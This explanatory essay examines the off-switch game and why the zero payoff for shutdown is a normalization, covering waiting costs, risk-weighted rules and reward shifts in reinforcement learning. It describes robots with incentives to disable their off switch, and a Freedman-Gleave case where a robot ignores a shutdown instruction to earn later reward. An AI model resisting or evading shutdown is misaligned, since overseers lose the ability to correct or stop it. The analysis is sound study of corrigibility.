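# What the zero payoff for switching off assumes in the off-switch game

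## How the off-switch game works and where the zero appears

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine and a person who can turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, and a conference version followed in 2017. The researchers wanted to know when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working. A machine that pursues a fixed objective will usually achieve less of it if it is turned off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

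The remedy proposed in "The Off-Switch Game" is to leave the machine unsure of what the person wants and have it treat her use of the switch as evidence about that. The paper compares its game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model that represents many more complicated situations. It sets the payoff when the machine is off to zero, "without loss of generality".

### Utilities, beliefs and moves

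A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) defines it so that one outcome gets at least as high a number as another exactly when the person likes it at least as much. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility of a choice is the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For example, a bet on a fair coin that yields a utility of either 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5.

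The game has two players, a human overseer (H) who can press the off switch and a robot (R). The robot tries to maximise the overseer's utility and has no separate goal, so both players receive the same payoff. The value of continuing, U_a, is how good the outcome is for the overseer if the robot's action goes through. She knows U_a but cannot write her preferences down for the robot. The robot has only a belief about U_a, a probability distribution over its possible values. Wängberg and colleagues describe a preliminary move in which Nature draws U_a and lets only the overseer see it. The robot has no private knowledge. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) trace this assumption through the earlier work on shutdown.

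The robot moves first, and it has three moves.

- Act (the paper's *a*): it goes ahead without asking. Disabling the off switch is one way of doing this, but any route around the overseer counts.
- Wait (*w(a)*): it tells the overseer what it would like to do and pauses. She either switches it off or lets it go ahead, in which case it does what it proposed.
- Off (*s*): it switches itself off.

The payoffs, in the paper's own arrangement, are these:

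| Robot's move | Overseer chooses to switch it off | Overseer chooses to let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U_a |
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Off | 0 | 0 |

Three of the six cells contain zero. The two in the bottom row describe the same outcome, because the overseer has nothing to decide once the robot has switched itself off. They are separate cells only because the table pairs every move of the robot with every choice of hers. The third zero is at the top left, where the robot paused and she pressed the switch. The game has only four endings when drawn as a tree. Slides from a talk by Russell on the Future of Life Institute's site (2019) show it that way, with zero under "switch self off" and "switch robot off" and the value of the action under the other two.

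In the model, the overseer therefore gets zero whether the robot shuts itself down or she switches it off after a pause. She also gets the same payoff, U_a, whether she approves a proposal or the robot acts unasked. This second equality is easy to miss because it doesn't involve a zero, but it means the model leaves out any loss from delay or from taking up her attention. Losses from waiting need separate treatment because a choice of scale cannot remove them.

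Setting the value of stopping, U_o, to zero is a separate assumption from giving both kinds of stopping the same value. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, drop only the first assumption. They replace the zero with the utility of the status quo, both when the robot does nothing and when the human switches it off. The robot has to estimate this utility, just as it estimates the value of its proposal. Deferring is still optimal in their version, provided that the human is rational, the robot is uncertain and communication is free.

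### The incentive to defer

Deference is the robot's choice to wait and let the overseer decide. Whether it pays depends on how she will decide, so the authors describe her by a policy π, which gives, for each value of U_a, the probability that she lets the action go ahead. The incentive to defer, Δ, is then the expected value of waiting minus the better of the robot's two other moves:

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0}

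Here E is the expected value under the robot's belief. The zero inside the braces is the payoff for switching off. The first term leaves out a second zero. The payoff is also zero when the overseer presses the switch, so those cases add nothing to the average. (The paper's prose describes Δ as the gap between acting and the next best option, but in its formula and proofs Δ is the gap between waiting and the better of the other two options.) If Δ is positive, the robot does best to wait. If Δ is negative, it does better to act or switch itself off, whichever has the higher expected value.

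The main result, Theorem 1, assumes a rational overseer, who lets the action go ahead if U_a is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise. Under this assumption, waiting is never worse than either alternative, so Δ ≥ 0. If the robot gives some probability to U_a being positive and some to its being negative, waiting is strictly better than both, so Δ > 0.

The proof compares waiting with each alternative, starting with acting. When U_a is zero or more, the overseer approves, so waiting and acting lead to the same payoff. When U_a is negative, acting brings the loss, while waiting brings zero because she presses the switch. Waiting is therefore better than acting by the average size of the loss when there is one, multiplied by the probability of a loss.

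Now compare waiting with off. If U_a is negative both end at zero. If U_a is positive, off still gives zero but waiting gives U_a, because she approves. Waiting is ahead by the average size of the gain multiplied by its probability. Neither advantage can be negative, and Δ is the smaller of the two, since the robot has to compare waiting with its best alternative:

Δ = min{ P(U_a < 0) · E[−U_a | U_a < 0], P(U_a > 0) · E[U_a | U_a > 0] }

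The vertical bar means "given that". Both products are above zero exactly when the robot thinks U_a could be positive or negative, which is the second part of the theorem. If the robot is sure of the sign, one product is zero, and so is Δ. A robot certain that its action is good expects the overseer to approve every time, so waiting and acting have the same expected payoff. It then has no reason to disable the switch and no reason to keep it, and this tie depends on the overseer never making a mistake.

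In an invented example, a robot is about to place an order for its overseer. Nothing has begun, so no money has moved and no supplier is waiting. The robot believes the order is worth +6 to her with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, but she knows which value is correct.

- Acting gives 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2.
- Off gives 0.
- Waiting gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6, because she approves the good order and stops the bad one.

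Acting is the better alternative to waiting, so Δ = 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. This is the loss of 4 that the overseer prevents, multiplied by its probability of 0.4.

The theorem fixes the sign of Δ but does little to constrain its size. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10 and asking first has 18, so Δ is 8. Neth then shifts the range to −10 to 90, which makes the assistant 90 per cent sure that she wants the room. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. The assistant still has an incentive to defer, but it would disappear if asking reduced the payoff by just 0.5.

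Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted Δ for a robot whose belief about U_a follows a bell curve. Δ rises as the curve widens and falls as its centre moves away from zero in either direction. The plot is symmetric around zero because the best alternative to waiting is acting when the action's expected value is positive and switching off when it is negative. Zero is therefore also the point at which a robot with no one to ask would change between acting and switching off.

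### What waiting has in common with information

"The Off-Switch Game" calls the robot's reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose someone has to choose between several options and can first learn which of several things is true. For each thing she might learn, take the highest expected utility she could then get, and average these by how likely she is to learn each one. Good showed that this average is never below the highest expected utility she can get by choosing now. After learning, she can still pick the option she would have picked anyway, and she gains whenever the news changes her choice.

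In the order example, the relevant fact is the sign of U_a. If the robot could look it up, it would place the good order and drop the bad one, for an expected value of 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. Waiting gives the same 3.6, because a rational overseer allows the order if U_a is positive and stops it if U_a is negative, which also reveals the sign to the robot.

Neth sets out the conditions for Good's theorem. The person choosing must maximise expected utility and be certain that she will revise her probabilities by the standard rule for conditional probability. Learning must also leave her options and utilities unchanged. The payoff table in the off-switch game implicitly assumes this last condition, because U_a is the same after a pause as without one. The condition can fail in ordinary ways. For example, Neth mentions that a proposal might itself change what the user wants.

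The analogy between gathering information and deferring is also inexact. Someone who gathers information still makes the decision and can discount a source she distrusts, whereas a robot that waits lets the overseer decide. This makes no difference as long as the overseer's answer is always right and always gets through. But Neth points out that an agent can value information without deferring when signals mislead, for instance when a noisy channel turns a "yes" into a "no". A similar problem arises when overseers themselves make mistakes, and it gets worse when stopping causes a loss.

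Ahmed and Salow doubt that Good's theorem holds in general. In *Don't Look Now*, they offer a different rule: "make your act depend on the answer to a question". This describes fairly well what waiting achieves in the game. The question is whether U_a is positive, and a robot that waits ensures that its action goes ahead only if the answer is yes.

### Why lightning gives no reason to wait

A switch-off that is independent of U_a gives the robot no information about U_a. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with lightning, using a variant of the game in which chance replaces the overseer's decision. The robot's action goes ahead with a fixed probability p, whatever the value of U_a. Waiting is then worth p · E[U_a] + (1 − p) · 0, a weighted average of the value of acting and the value of switching off. This average cannot exceed the larger of the two values, so waiting can at best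 tie with the better option.

If lightning replaces the overseer in the order example and strikes 40 per cent of the time, as often as the overseer would have refused, waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, against 2 for acting. Δ therefore falls from 1.6 to −0.8. The robot is switched off equally often in both cases, but the overseer stops all the bad orders and none of the good ones, while lightning stops 40 per cent of each. The robot's reason to wait comes from the link between the switch-off and U_a, which is absent in the lightning case.

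Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see this variant as essentially the same as an earlier model, the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues (2015). Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that the machine would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the best result available in that model was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. Their own robot does better than indifference because it knows the human has a reason for pressing the switch.

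In the order and hotel examples, nothing is under way when the robot pauses. Switching it off leaves the world as it was, so the zero can naturally be read as "nothing happens". But people also switch machines off partway through a task. Suppose the robot has already placed the order, the supplier has started work, and cancelling now would bring a fee. In *The Off Switch*, undated slides for a talk on the model, Hadfield-Menell lists the expense of turning an agent off among the "ordinary" engineering challenges, apart from the "extraordinary" one of an agent that resists. The slides also give the shutdown payoff its own symbol, where the paper has zero. Can the payoff for off still be zero if stopping has a cost?

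## Why the payoff for stopping can be set to zero

The payoff for off can stay at zero even when stopping does a lot of harm, as long as the value of continuing is raised by the amount of that harm. A choice depends only on the differences between utilities, so any one outcome can be assigned zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assigned it to the outcome in which the robot is off.

### Why utility has no natural zero

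In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure the strength of a person's preferences by the gambles she would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery whose prize is a trip to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in her preferences.

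Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and it gets 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Each number in the second set is four times the corresponding number in the first, plus one, so both sets describe the same preferences. Her choices determine where Bangkok lies between the other two cities, but they give no reason to use one set of numbers over the other. The entry concludes that "there is no such thing as the absolute utility of an option", at least without further assumptions.

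Any two utility scales for the same preferences are related in this way:

u′ = a · u + b, with a greater than zero

The number a changes the unit and b moves the zero, but neither affects which option is chosen. An expected utility is an average whose weights add up to one, so the change multiplies every option's expected utility by a and then adds b, which leaves the options in the same order.

Unlike utility, length has a fixed zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out. If two planks laid end to end are as long as a third, their lengths add up to the third's. Adding 7 inches to every measurement would make this false, so we can choose only the unit.

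The same entry has an example that resembles the off-switch game. A walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 whatever the weather, because she stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, which gives an expected utility of 4, so she should take it. If we subtract 5 from every payoff, taking the umbrella is worth 0, and leaving it is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't, which gives an expected utility of −1. She should still take it, by the same margin of 1. She would also still rather stay dry without carrying an umbrella, so the payoff of 0 doesn't mean that carrying one is no trouble.

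The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. The entry also gives an example with utilities of 4, 2 and 8 in place of 5, 0 and 10. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has a higher expected utility (4.4) than taking it (4), so the advice is reversed. The switch to 4, 2 and 8 is therefore not a normalization, which is a choice of zero point that leaves every decision unchanged.

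### The payoff table with a value for stopping

Here is the payoff table of the off-switch game with the value of stopping, U_o, in place of the three zeros:

| Robot's move | Overseer chooses to switch it off | Overseer chooses to let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | U_o | U_a |
| Act | U_a | U_a |
| Off | U_o | U_o |

Subtracting U_o from all six cells gives the original table with D = U_a − U_o, the net value of continuing, in place of U_a. The cells for stopping are zero again. If stopping loses k units of utility, so that U_o = −k, then D = U_a + k, and k appears in the cells for continuing instead of the cells for stopping.

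In an invented example, a robot is halfway through repairing a roof. It has stripped off the old tiles and is doing the repair badly. Payoffs are measured relative to the house before the robot began, excluding the money already spent on new tiles. Finishing the repair is worth −2 because the new roof will leak a little. Stopping now is worth −10 because it leaves the house open to the weather. The stopping cost k is therefore 10, and D = −2 − (−10) = +8.

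| Outcome | Payoff | For the roof | Payoff minus U_o | For the roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action goes through | U_a | −2 | D | 8 |
| The robot is off | U_o | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Finishing is better than stopping by 8 in both versions. The subtraction has to cover both rows, because putting zero in the row for off and leaving the other row at −2 would make stopping look better by 2, when it is really worse by 8.

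The money already spent on tiles does not change D. Suppose the tiles cost 3. That money is gone whether the robot finishes or stops, so counting it lowers the two payoffs to −5 and −13, and the difference is still 8.

### When the value of stopping varies

So far U_o has been one number, and subtracting it only shifts the zero point. But the value of stopping often depends on facts that nobody knows in advance, or that only one player knows. Suppose leaving the house open is worth −10 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, because a roofer can then do the job properly. Finishing the poor repair is worth −2 in either case. Rain and dry weather are equally likely. The overseer has seen a reliable forecast, and the robot hasn't.

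If the robot waits, she lets it finish when rain is coming and stops it when the weather will be dry. The table gives the payoffs before and after subtracting the value of stopping in each kind of weather.

| Robot's move | Rain | Dry | Expected | Rain, minus U_o | Dry, minus U_o | Expected, minus U_o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | −2 | −2 | 8 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Off | −10 | −1 | −5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
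| Wait | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

We now subtract −10 in one column and −1 in the other, because no single constant would make the payoff for switching off zero in both. This goes beyond the change of scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows. Even so, all three expected payoffs have risen by 5.5, so waiting is still best and still beats acting by 0.5.

This holds in general. To prove it, let the state S be every fact that affects the payoffs, including the weather and the overseer's own preferences. Chance settles S before anyone moves, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), where nature draws a state, each player observes something about it, and then they move. The shared payoff is U_a(S) if the action goes through and U_o(S) if it does not.

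Take either player at the moment of choosing, and let I be whatever that player knows. For any available move m,

E[payoff(m) − U_o(S) | I] = E[payoff(m) | I] − E[U_o(S) | I]

The last term, the player's own estimate of what stopping is worth, does not contain m. Subtracting U_o(S) therefore lowers every move's expected payoff by the same amount (or raises it, if the estimate is negative), and the best move stays best. This holds whether I is a complete description of the state, a vague forecast or nothing at all. If the overseer in the example had no forecast, she would let the robot finish every time, since D is 3.5 on average. Waiting would then tie with acting, at −2 on the first scale and 3.5 on the second.

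The overseer chooses only after the robot has waited. If the robot waits in some states and acts in others, its waiting is evidence about S and belongs in I. This evidence may change her estimate of U_o(S), but the new estimate applies equally to letting the robot go ahead and to switching it off, so it cancels out of her comparison too.

The argument also applies to policy pairs, which consist of one decision rule for each player. A pair is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected shared payoff. Subtracting U_o(S) changes every pair's expected payoff by the same amount, E[U_o(S)], so any optimal pair remains optimal. This also explains why deferring stayed optimal when Benavoli and colleagues replaced the zero.

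All of this assumes that U_o(S) is the same whatever the players do. That assumption can fail, for example when the robot's earlier moves change the payoff for stopping.

### The incentive to defer in terms of D

The incentive to defer, Δ, keeps its form. With the overseer's policy π now depending on the state, the expected payoffs of the three moves are:

- Wait: E[π · U_a + (1 − π) · U_o] = E[U_o] + E[π · D]
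- Act: E[U_a] = E[U_o] + E[D]
- Off: E[U_o]

E[U_o] appears in all three and cancels when one is subtracted from another, which leaves

Δ = E[π · D] − max{E[D], 0}

This is the original formula with D in place of U_a. Δ is also still the smaller of waiting's advantages over acting and over off, in that order:

Δ = min{E[−D · (1 − π)], E[D · π]}

In the weather example, the two terms are 0.5 and 4, so Δ is 0.5. Garber and colleagues' algorithm for finding the robot's best reply to a given overseer computes the same two advantages from a general U_o. Rearranging their expressions leaves only D.

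Theorem 1 also holds with D in place of U_a, provided the overseer knows D. Her original rule for approving an action already compared the action with stopping, because the payoff for stopping was zero.

The robot's uncertainty must therefore be about the difference between the two values. In the weather example, it knows that finishing is worth −2 but not how bad stopping would be, so it should wait for the overseer. If it had no one to ask, it should finish the repair, since stopping is worth −5.5 on average. Applying the theorem to the −2 alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that the robot has nothing to learn from the overseer and should simply switch itself off.

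Conversely, the robot may be very unsure about both U_a and U_o and still be certain of D, if the two rise and fall together. Suppose it has no idea how much the house is worth to the overseer, but knows that finishing the roof will always leave her better off than stopping. It then learns nothing useful from her decision, so Δ is zero.

Moving the zero does not change Δ, but changing the unit does. If all utilities double, Δ doubles too, and only its sign stays the same. So when someone compares Δ with the utility lost by asking, as in Neth's hotel example, both numbers have to be in the same unit.

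### What the subtraction removes

The normalized payoffs for the roof are 8 and 0. Suppose a second robot is working on a different house, whose old roof was leaking badly. This robot works well, and even the half-finished repair is an improvement. If zero is again the house before work began, finishing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2. D is 8, so the normalized payoffs are again 8 and 0, even though the first owner is choosing between two bad outcomes and the second between two good ones.

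The two jobs should look the same if the only question is what to do next, since both robots should finish. But the normalized payoffs don't show whether either job was worth starting. That requires adding the outcome in which the robot never began, which was zero on the first scale. After the subtraction it becomes 10 for the botched roof and −2 for the good one. The owner of the botched roof would therefore have been better off without the robot (10 against 8), while the other owner would have been worse off (−2 against 8). The game's table includes neither the 10 nor the −2, because by the time the robot can wait, act or switch itself off, it can no longer return the house to its untouched state.

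Subtracting state by state also removes any comparison between states. In the weather example, a finished repair is worth −2 in the rain and −2 in the dry. After the subtraction, it is worth 8 in the rain and −1 in the dry. The 8 means that finishing matters more when it rains, not that the owner should hope for rain. A player who could influence the weather, or buy insurance against it, would go wrong by relying on the normalized numbers. The off-switch game has no such moves, so its players don't need the comparison between states.

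The expected payoff of the whole game also no longer measures how well things are going for the overseer. Waiting was worth −1.5 before the subtraction and 4 after it. The 4 is how much better off she is than she would be if the robot switched itself off at once.

### Two readings of the zero

The zero in the original table makes stopping the reference point from which the value of everything else is counted. It could also be read as a claim that stopping does no harm, but that claim isn't part of the model. The reference point can be set to zero "without loss of generality". The phrase would be false if the zero meant that stopping is harmless, because that would exclude cases like the half-repaired roof.

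The model can't express the second reading. Stopping does harm if it leaves the overseer worse off than she would have been in some other situation, such as the one before the robot began. The table contains only two outcomes, the one in which the action goes through and the one in which the robot is off. It has no third situation to compare stopping with, so no number in the cell for off could show whether stopping is harmful. The proof of Theorem 1 uses only whether continuing is better or worse than stopping.

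A payoff of zero is easy to read as harmless because stopping often is harmless in the examples. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that has code for deleting some of a user's files and may run it, ask first or do nothing. The user gains if the code suits her operating system, but the wrong code can crash her computer. Not running the code has a payoff of 0 and leaves her with a working computer and the files she wanted to delete.

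Another of their examples is harder to read this way. A novice or expert programmer has a codebase with few, some or many bugs, and the assistant can try to fix them all, at the risk of adding new ones. The paper's definition of the game lets the value of stopping depend on the state, but this example sets it to zero in every state, with the words "We normalize". A codebase with many bugs is presumably worse than one with few, yet both get zero. The zeros make sense only as reference points, one for each state, and the other payoffs are then values of D, which measure how much better or worse the attempt makes things. The paper uses this difference explicitly elsewhere, in the rule for a human who infers nothing from the assistant's having waited. She approves if the expected value of U_a − U_o, given what she has observed, is positive. Garber and colleagues kept both the state-dependent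 definition and this rule in the 2025 conference version.

The subtraction doesn't change any decision, so neither does reversing it. The third row below contains invented values for leaving the bugs alone, and the last two rows show the paper's payoffs with those values added back.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, fixing attempted (D) | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert, fixing attempted (D) | −4 | −1 | +2 |
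| Bugs left alone (invented U_o) | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Novice, fixing attempted (U_a) | +1 | −1 | −5 |
| Expert, fixing attempted (U_a) | −5 | −5 | −7 |

For a novice with many bugs, trying to fix them is worth +4 in the paper's table and −5 here. It is still the better choice, because leaving them alone is worth −9. The better choice is the same as before in all six states, even though trying to fix the bugs now has a negative payoff in five of them.

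## When the zero is more than a convention

Subtracting the value of stopping leaves every decision unchanged only if four conditions hold. In any given state, stopping must be worth the same however it comes about. The robot must maximise expected utility, and each payoff must cover everything that follows from an outcome. Finally, there must be no need to know whether stopping is good or bad in itself. If any of these conditions fails, setting the payoff for switching off to zero can change what the robot does or how safe it looks.

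### Stopping at once and stopping after a pause

The payoff table gives the same zero to a robot that switches itself off and to one that the overseer switches off after a pause. But suppose that in the order example, where the robot is unsure whether an order is worth carrying out, asking takes up time worth c to the overseer, whatever she decides. Switching off at once is still worth 0, but switching off after a pause is worth −c. Adding c to every payoff would bring −c up to 0, but it would also make switching off at once worth c. The two payoffs can't both be set to zero, because the gap between them is a real difference between the outcomes.

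The cost doesn't affect the overseer's choice. By the time she decides, she has already spent the time, so both of her options are lower by c. The robot chooses earlier, when it can still save her the time. Waiting is worth 3.6 − c to it and acting is still worth 2, so

Δ = 1.6 − c

The robot defers as long as c is below 1.6. Above that, it places the order without asking. If switching off is better than acting, a high cost of waiting makes the robot switch itself off instead.

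A cost that arises only if the overseer presses the switch works differently. Suppose the pause is free, but the supplier reserves stock in the meantime and charges a fee of q to release it. The overseer now stops the bad order only if q is below 4, since otherwise the fee is at least as bad as the order. For fees up to 4,

Δ = 0.4 × (4 − q)

The advantage of waiting over acting reaches zero at q = 4 and stays there, because she then has no reason to stop either order, so waiting and acting have the same result. A fee of this kind can remove the robot's reason to ask, but it can't make acting better than waiting.

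*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines how a robot's deference changes when asking the human takes time and effort. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) games, which include the off-switch game, a human and a robot share a utility function that only the human knows. Freedman and Gleave call a robot in the off-switch game "corrigible" if it gives the human the chance to switch it off before it acts. They point out that the human has to listen to each proposal and think about it while the robot stands idle. If the robot asks at every step of a long task, the time and effort spent on questions grow with the number of steps.

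Freedman and Gleave give the example of a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. This robot would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. They conclude that the best robot will probably reject plans full of questions, and so will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without asking. In the original game this counts as a failure to defer. But the robot still shuts off if someone tells it to, and Freedman and Gleave think people may prefer it to the one that always asks. They leave open whether to call it corrigible.

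One proposed remedy makes the problem worse. Overseers make more mistakes about long and complicated plans, so Freedman and Gleave suggest asking them only about small steps, which are easier to judge. This makes each answer more reliable but requires many more answers.

Freedman and Gleave also describe a game in which doing nothing and switching off have different values. In a one-round game, the two values are the same. Their game gives the robot 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the overseer tells it to shut off. From this, the robot learns only that the action isn't worth taking. Shutting off would earn it 0, but if it idles until the next round, it can propose the other action and may earn as much as 99, so it ignores the instruction.

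The remedy here is to give the overseer a third answer, "wait", meaning the robot should drop the proposal but stay on. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", a robot that trusts her judgement can infer that nothing else it might propose is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on.

### A waiting cost tied to the zero

A cost of waiting has to be on the same scale as the other payoffs. Benavoli and colleagues put a cost on messages between the human and the robot, including the extra message that deferring requires. They note that utilities learned from someone's choices have no absolute scale, so the cost can't be set independently of those utilities. As an example, they set the cost of a message to a fixed fraction γ of the absolute value of the status quo's utility.

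But that size depends on where the zero is. Here is the order example with three different zero points and γ = 0.1:

| Value of not ordering | Good order | Bad order | Cost of asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 26 | 16 | 2 | −0.4 |

The first three columns describe the same preferences in every row, but the robot asks in the first two rows and places the order without asking in the third. If the status quo is worth zero, sending a message loses no utility, whatever γ is. We could avoid this by making the loss a fraction of a difference between utilities. For example, a tenth of the gap between the good order and the bad one is 1 in every row.

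Benavoli and colleagues also conclude that, with any penalty above zero, a robot that is certain of the human's utilities will never defer, even if she is perfectly rational. In the original game such a robot was indifferent between waiting and its best alternative, and the smallest penalty breaks the tie. They advise a human who values her off switch not to penalise messages to the robot.

### Robots that give extra weight to bad outcomes

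In the proof that subtraction is harmless, the robot's estimate of what stopping is worth cancels out because expected utility is an average. The estimate might not cancel if the robot follows a rule other than maximizing expected utility.

Suppose a robot is carrying furniture out of a cellar during a storm. Payoffs are relative to having all the furniture undamaged. If the cellar stays dry, continuing is worth −2 because of a few scratches, and stopping is worth 0. If it floods, continuing is worth −5 because some pieces get wet, and stopping is worth −10 because everything left behind gets wet.

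A worst-case reasoner picks the move whose lowest payoff is highest. The lowest payoff is −5 for carrying on and −10 for stopping, so the robot carries on. Subtracting the value of stopping in each state makes stopping worth 0 in both, and carrying on worth −2 if the cellar stays dry and +5 if it floods. The lowest payoff for carrying on is now −2, which is less than 0, so the robot stops.

The overseer's preferences are the same in both versions. But the subtraction removed the comparison between a flood and a dry cellar, which a robot that reasons from the worst case uses to decide which outcomes to guard against. For such a robot, we can safely subtract only an amount that is the same in every state.

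Less extreme rules can also give a different answer after the subtraction. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. In one version for two outcomes, the robot takes the value of the worse one and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. If a flood has a probability of one half, the improvement counts for a quarter instead of a half. The table compares three rules, assuming the overseer knows whether the cellar will flood and chooses correctly if the robot waits.

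| Rule | Act | Off | Wait | Act, minus U_o | Off, minus U_o | Wait, minus U_o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −5 | −10 | −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted | −4.25 | −7.5 | −3.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Expected utility | −3.5 | −5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

When there is no one to ask, the risk-weighted robot reverses its choice between the two versions, as the worst-case reasoner does. The expected-utility maximiser carries on in both.

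If the robot can ask, the subtraction can also change how much payoff it would give up for an answer. For the expected-utility maximiser, Δ is 1 in both versions. For the risk-weighted robot, Δ is 0.5 before the subtraction and 1.25 afterwards, so if waiting lowered its payoff by 1, it would ask only in the second version. The worst-case reasoner gains nothing from asking in either version, because waiting ties with its best alternative. If waiting lowered its payoff even slightly, it would carry on without asking in the first version and switch itself off in the second.

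Some cautious rules don't have this problem. Suppose that, for each state, the robot calculates how far each move falls short of the better of carrying on and stopping, then picks the move whose largest shortfall is smallest. Carrying on falls short by at most 2 and stopping by at most 5, so the robot carries on when it has no one to ask. The subtraction doesn't change these shortfalls.

Good's theorem doesn't cover robots that don't maximise expected utility, so Neth also warns that they may not want to learn. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes will also give extra weight to the chance that evidence misleads it, and may prefer to do without the evidence. A robot that uses a range of probabilities when it knows too little to settle on one number may also prefer this. Even if such robots are less likely to defer, Neth argues that giving up these designs would be a significant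 loss, because many people dislike risk and ambiguity and may want machines that share their attitude.

Neth also doubts that even an expected-utility maximiser could be certain of revising its probabilities correctly, which Good's theorem requires. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced machine would probably realise that its own updating could go wrong. If it gives any probability to such an error, it does best to refuse free information in some situations.

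These objections have little force in the original game, where the overseer knows U_a and makes no mistakes. Waiting leads to the better of the two outcomes in every state, so even a very cautious robot has no reason to rank it below acting or switching off. If her answer takes effect automatically, the robot doesn't have to revise any probabilities either, so in Neth's account the aversion to learning arises in a version of the game where the robot chooses again after hearing her. The objections matter more when her answers can be misleading, which is more likely if she has to judge a stopping cost that she can't see clearly.

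### Rewards added up step by step

Each payoff in the off-switch game covers a whole outcome, including what happens after the robot is off. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training machines, the designer usually gives a reward at each step, and the machine tries to maximise the total. So the designer has to decide what the steps after shutdown are worth.

Suppose a robot has three steps of work left, each with a reward of −1, and gets nothing after shutdown. Continuing is worth −3 and stopping is worth 0, so it stops. The designer then adds 2 to the reward for each working step to avoid negative numbers. Continuing is now worth 3, so the robot keeps working.

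| Rewards | Continue for three steps | Shut down now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for each working step, 0 for each step after shutdown | −3 | 0 | Shut down |
| 2 added to working steps only | 3 | 0 | Continue |
| 2 added to every step, including those after shutdown | 3 | 6 | Shut down |

In the last row, the steps after shutdown also get the extra 2, so stopping is again better by 3, as it was at the start. The shift is harmless only if both options receive it for the same number of steps.

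With n steps left, D is the sum, over those steps, of the reward for working minus the reward for being off. Adding b to both rewards at every step leaves D unchanged. Adding b only to the reward for working raises D by n × b, which rewards the robot for staying on. With thirty steps left, the extra 2 per step would raise D by 60.

This mistake is easy to make because a stopped program collects no rewards, and a missing reward counts as zero in a sum. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found such a hidden zero in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a generally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. In AIXI's model of the world, the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing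 and acting for good. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, for example, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying at that step.

The missing 0.1 adds nothing to the agent's expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step, even though no one explicitly set that reward to 0.

They then consider an agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward is negative and at least one action has a value other than zero, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, the agent takes it. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. This surprised them, because adding a constant to the rewards normally doesn't change what an agent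 does. Here it does, because the reward for death stays at 0 while the others move. A designer can avoid the effect by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it along with the rest.

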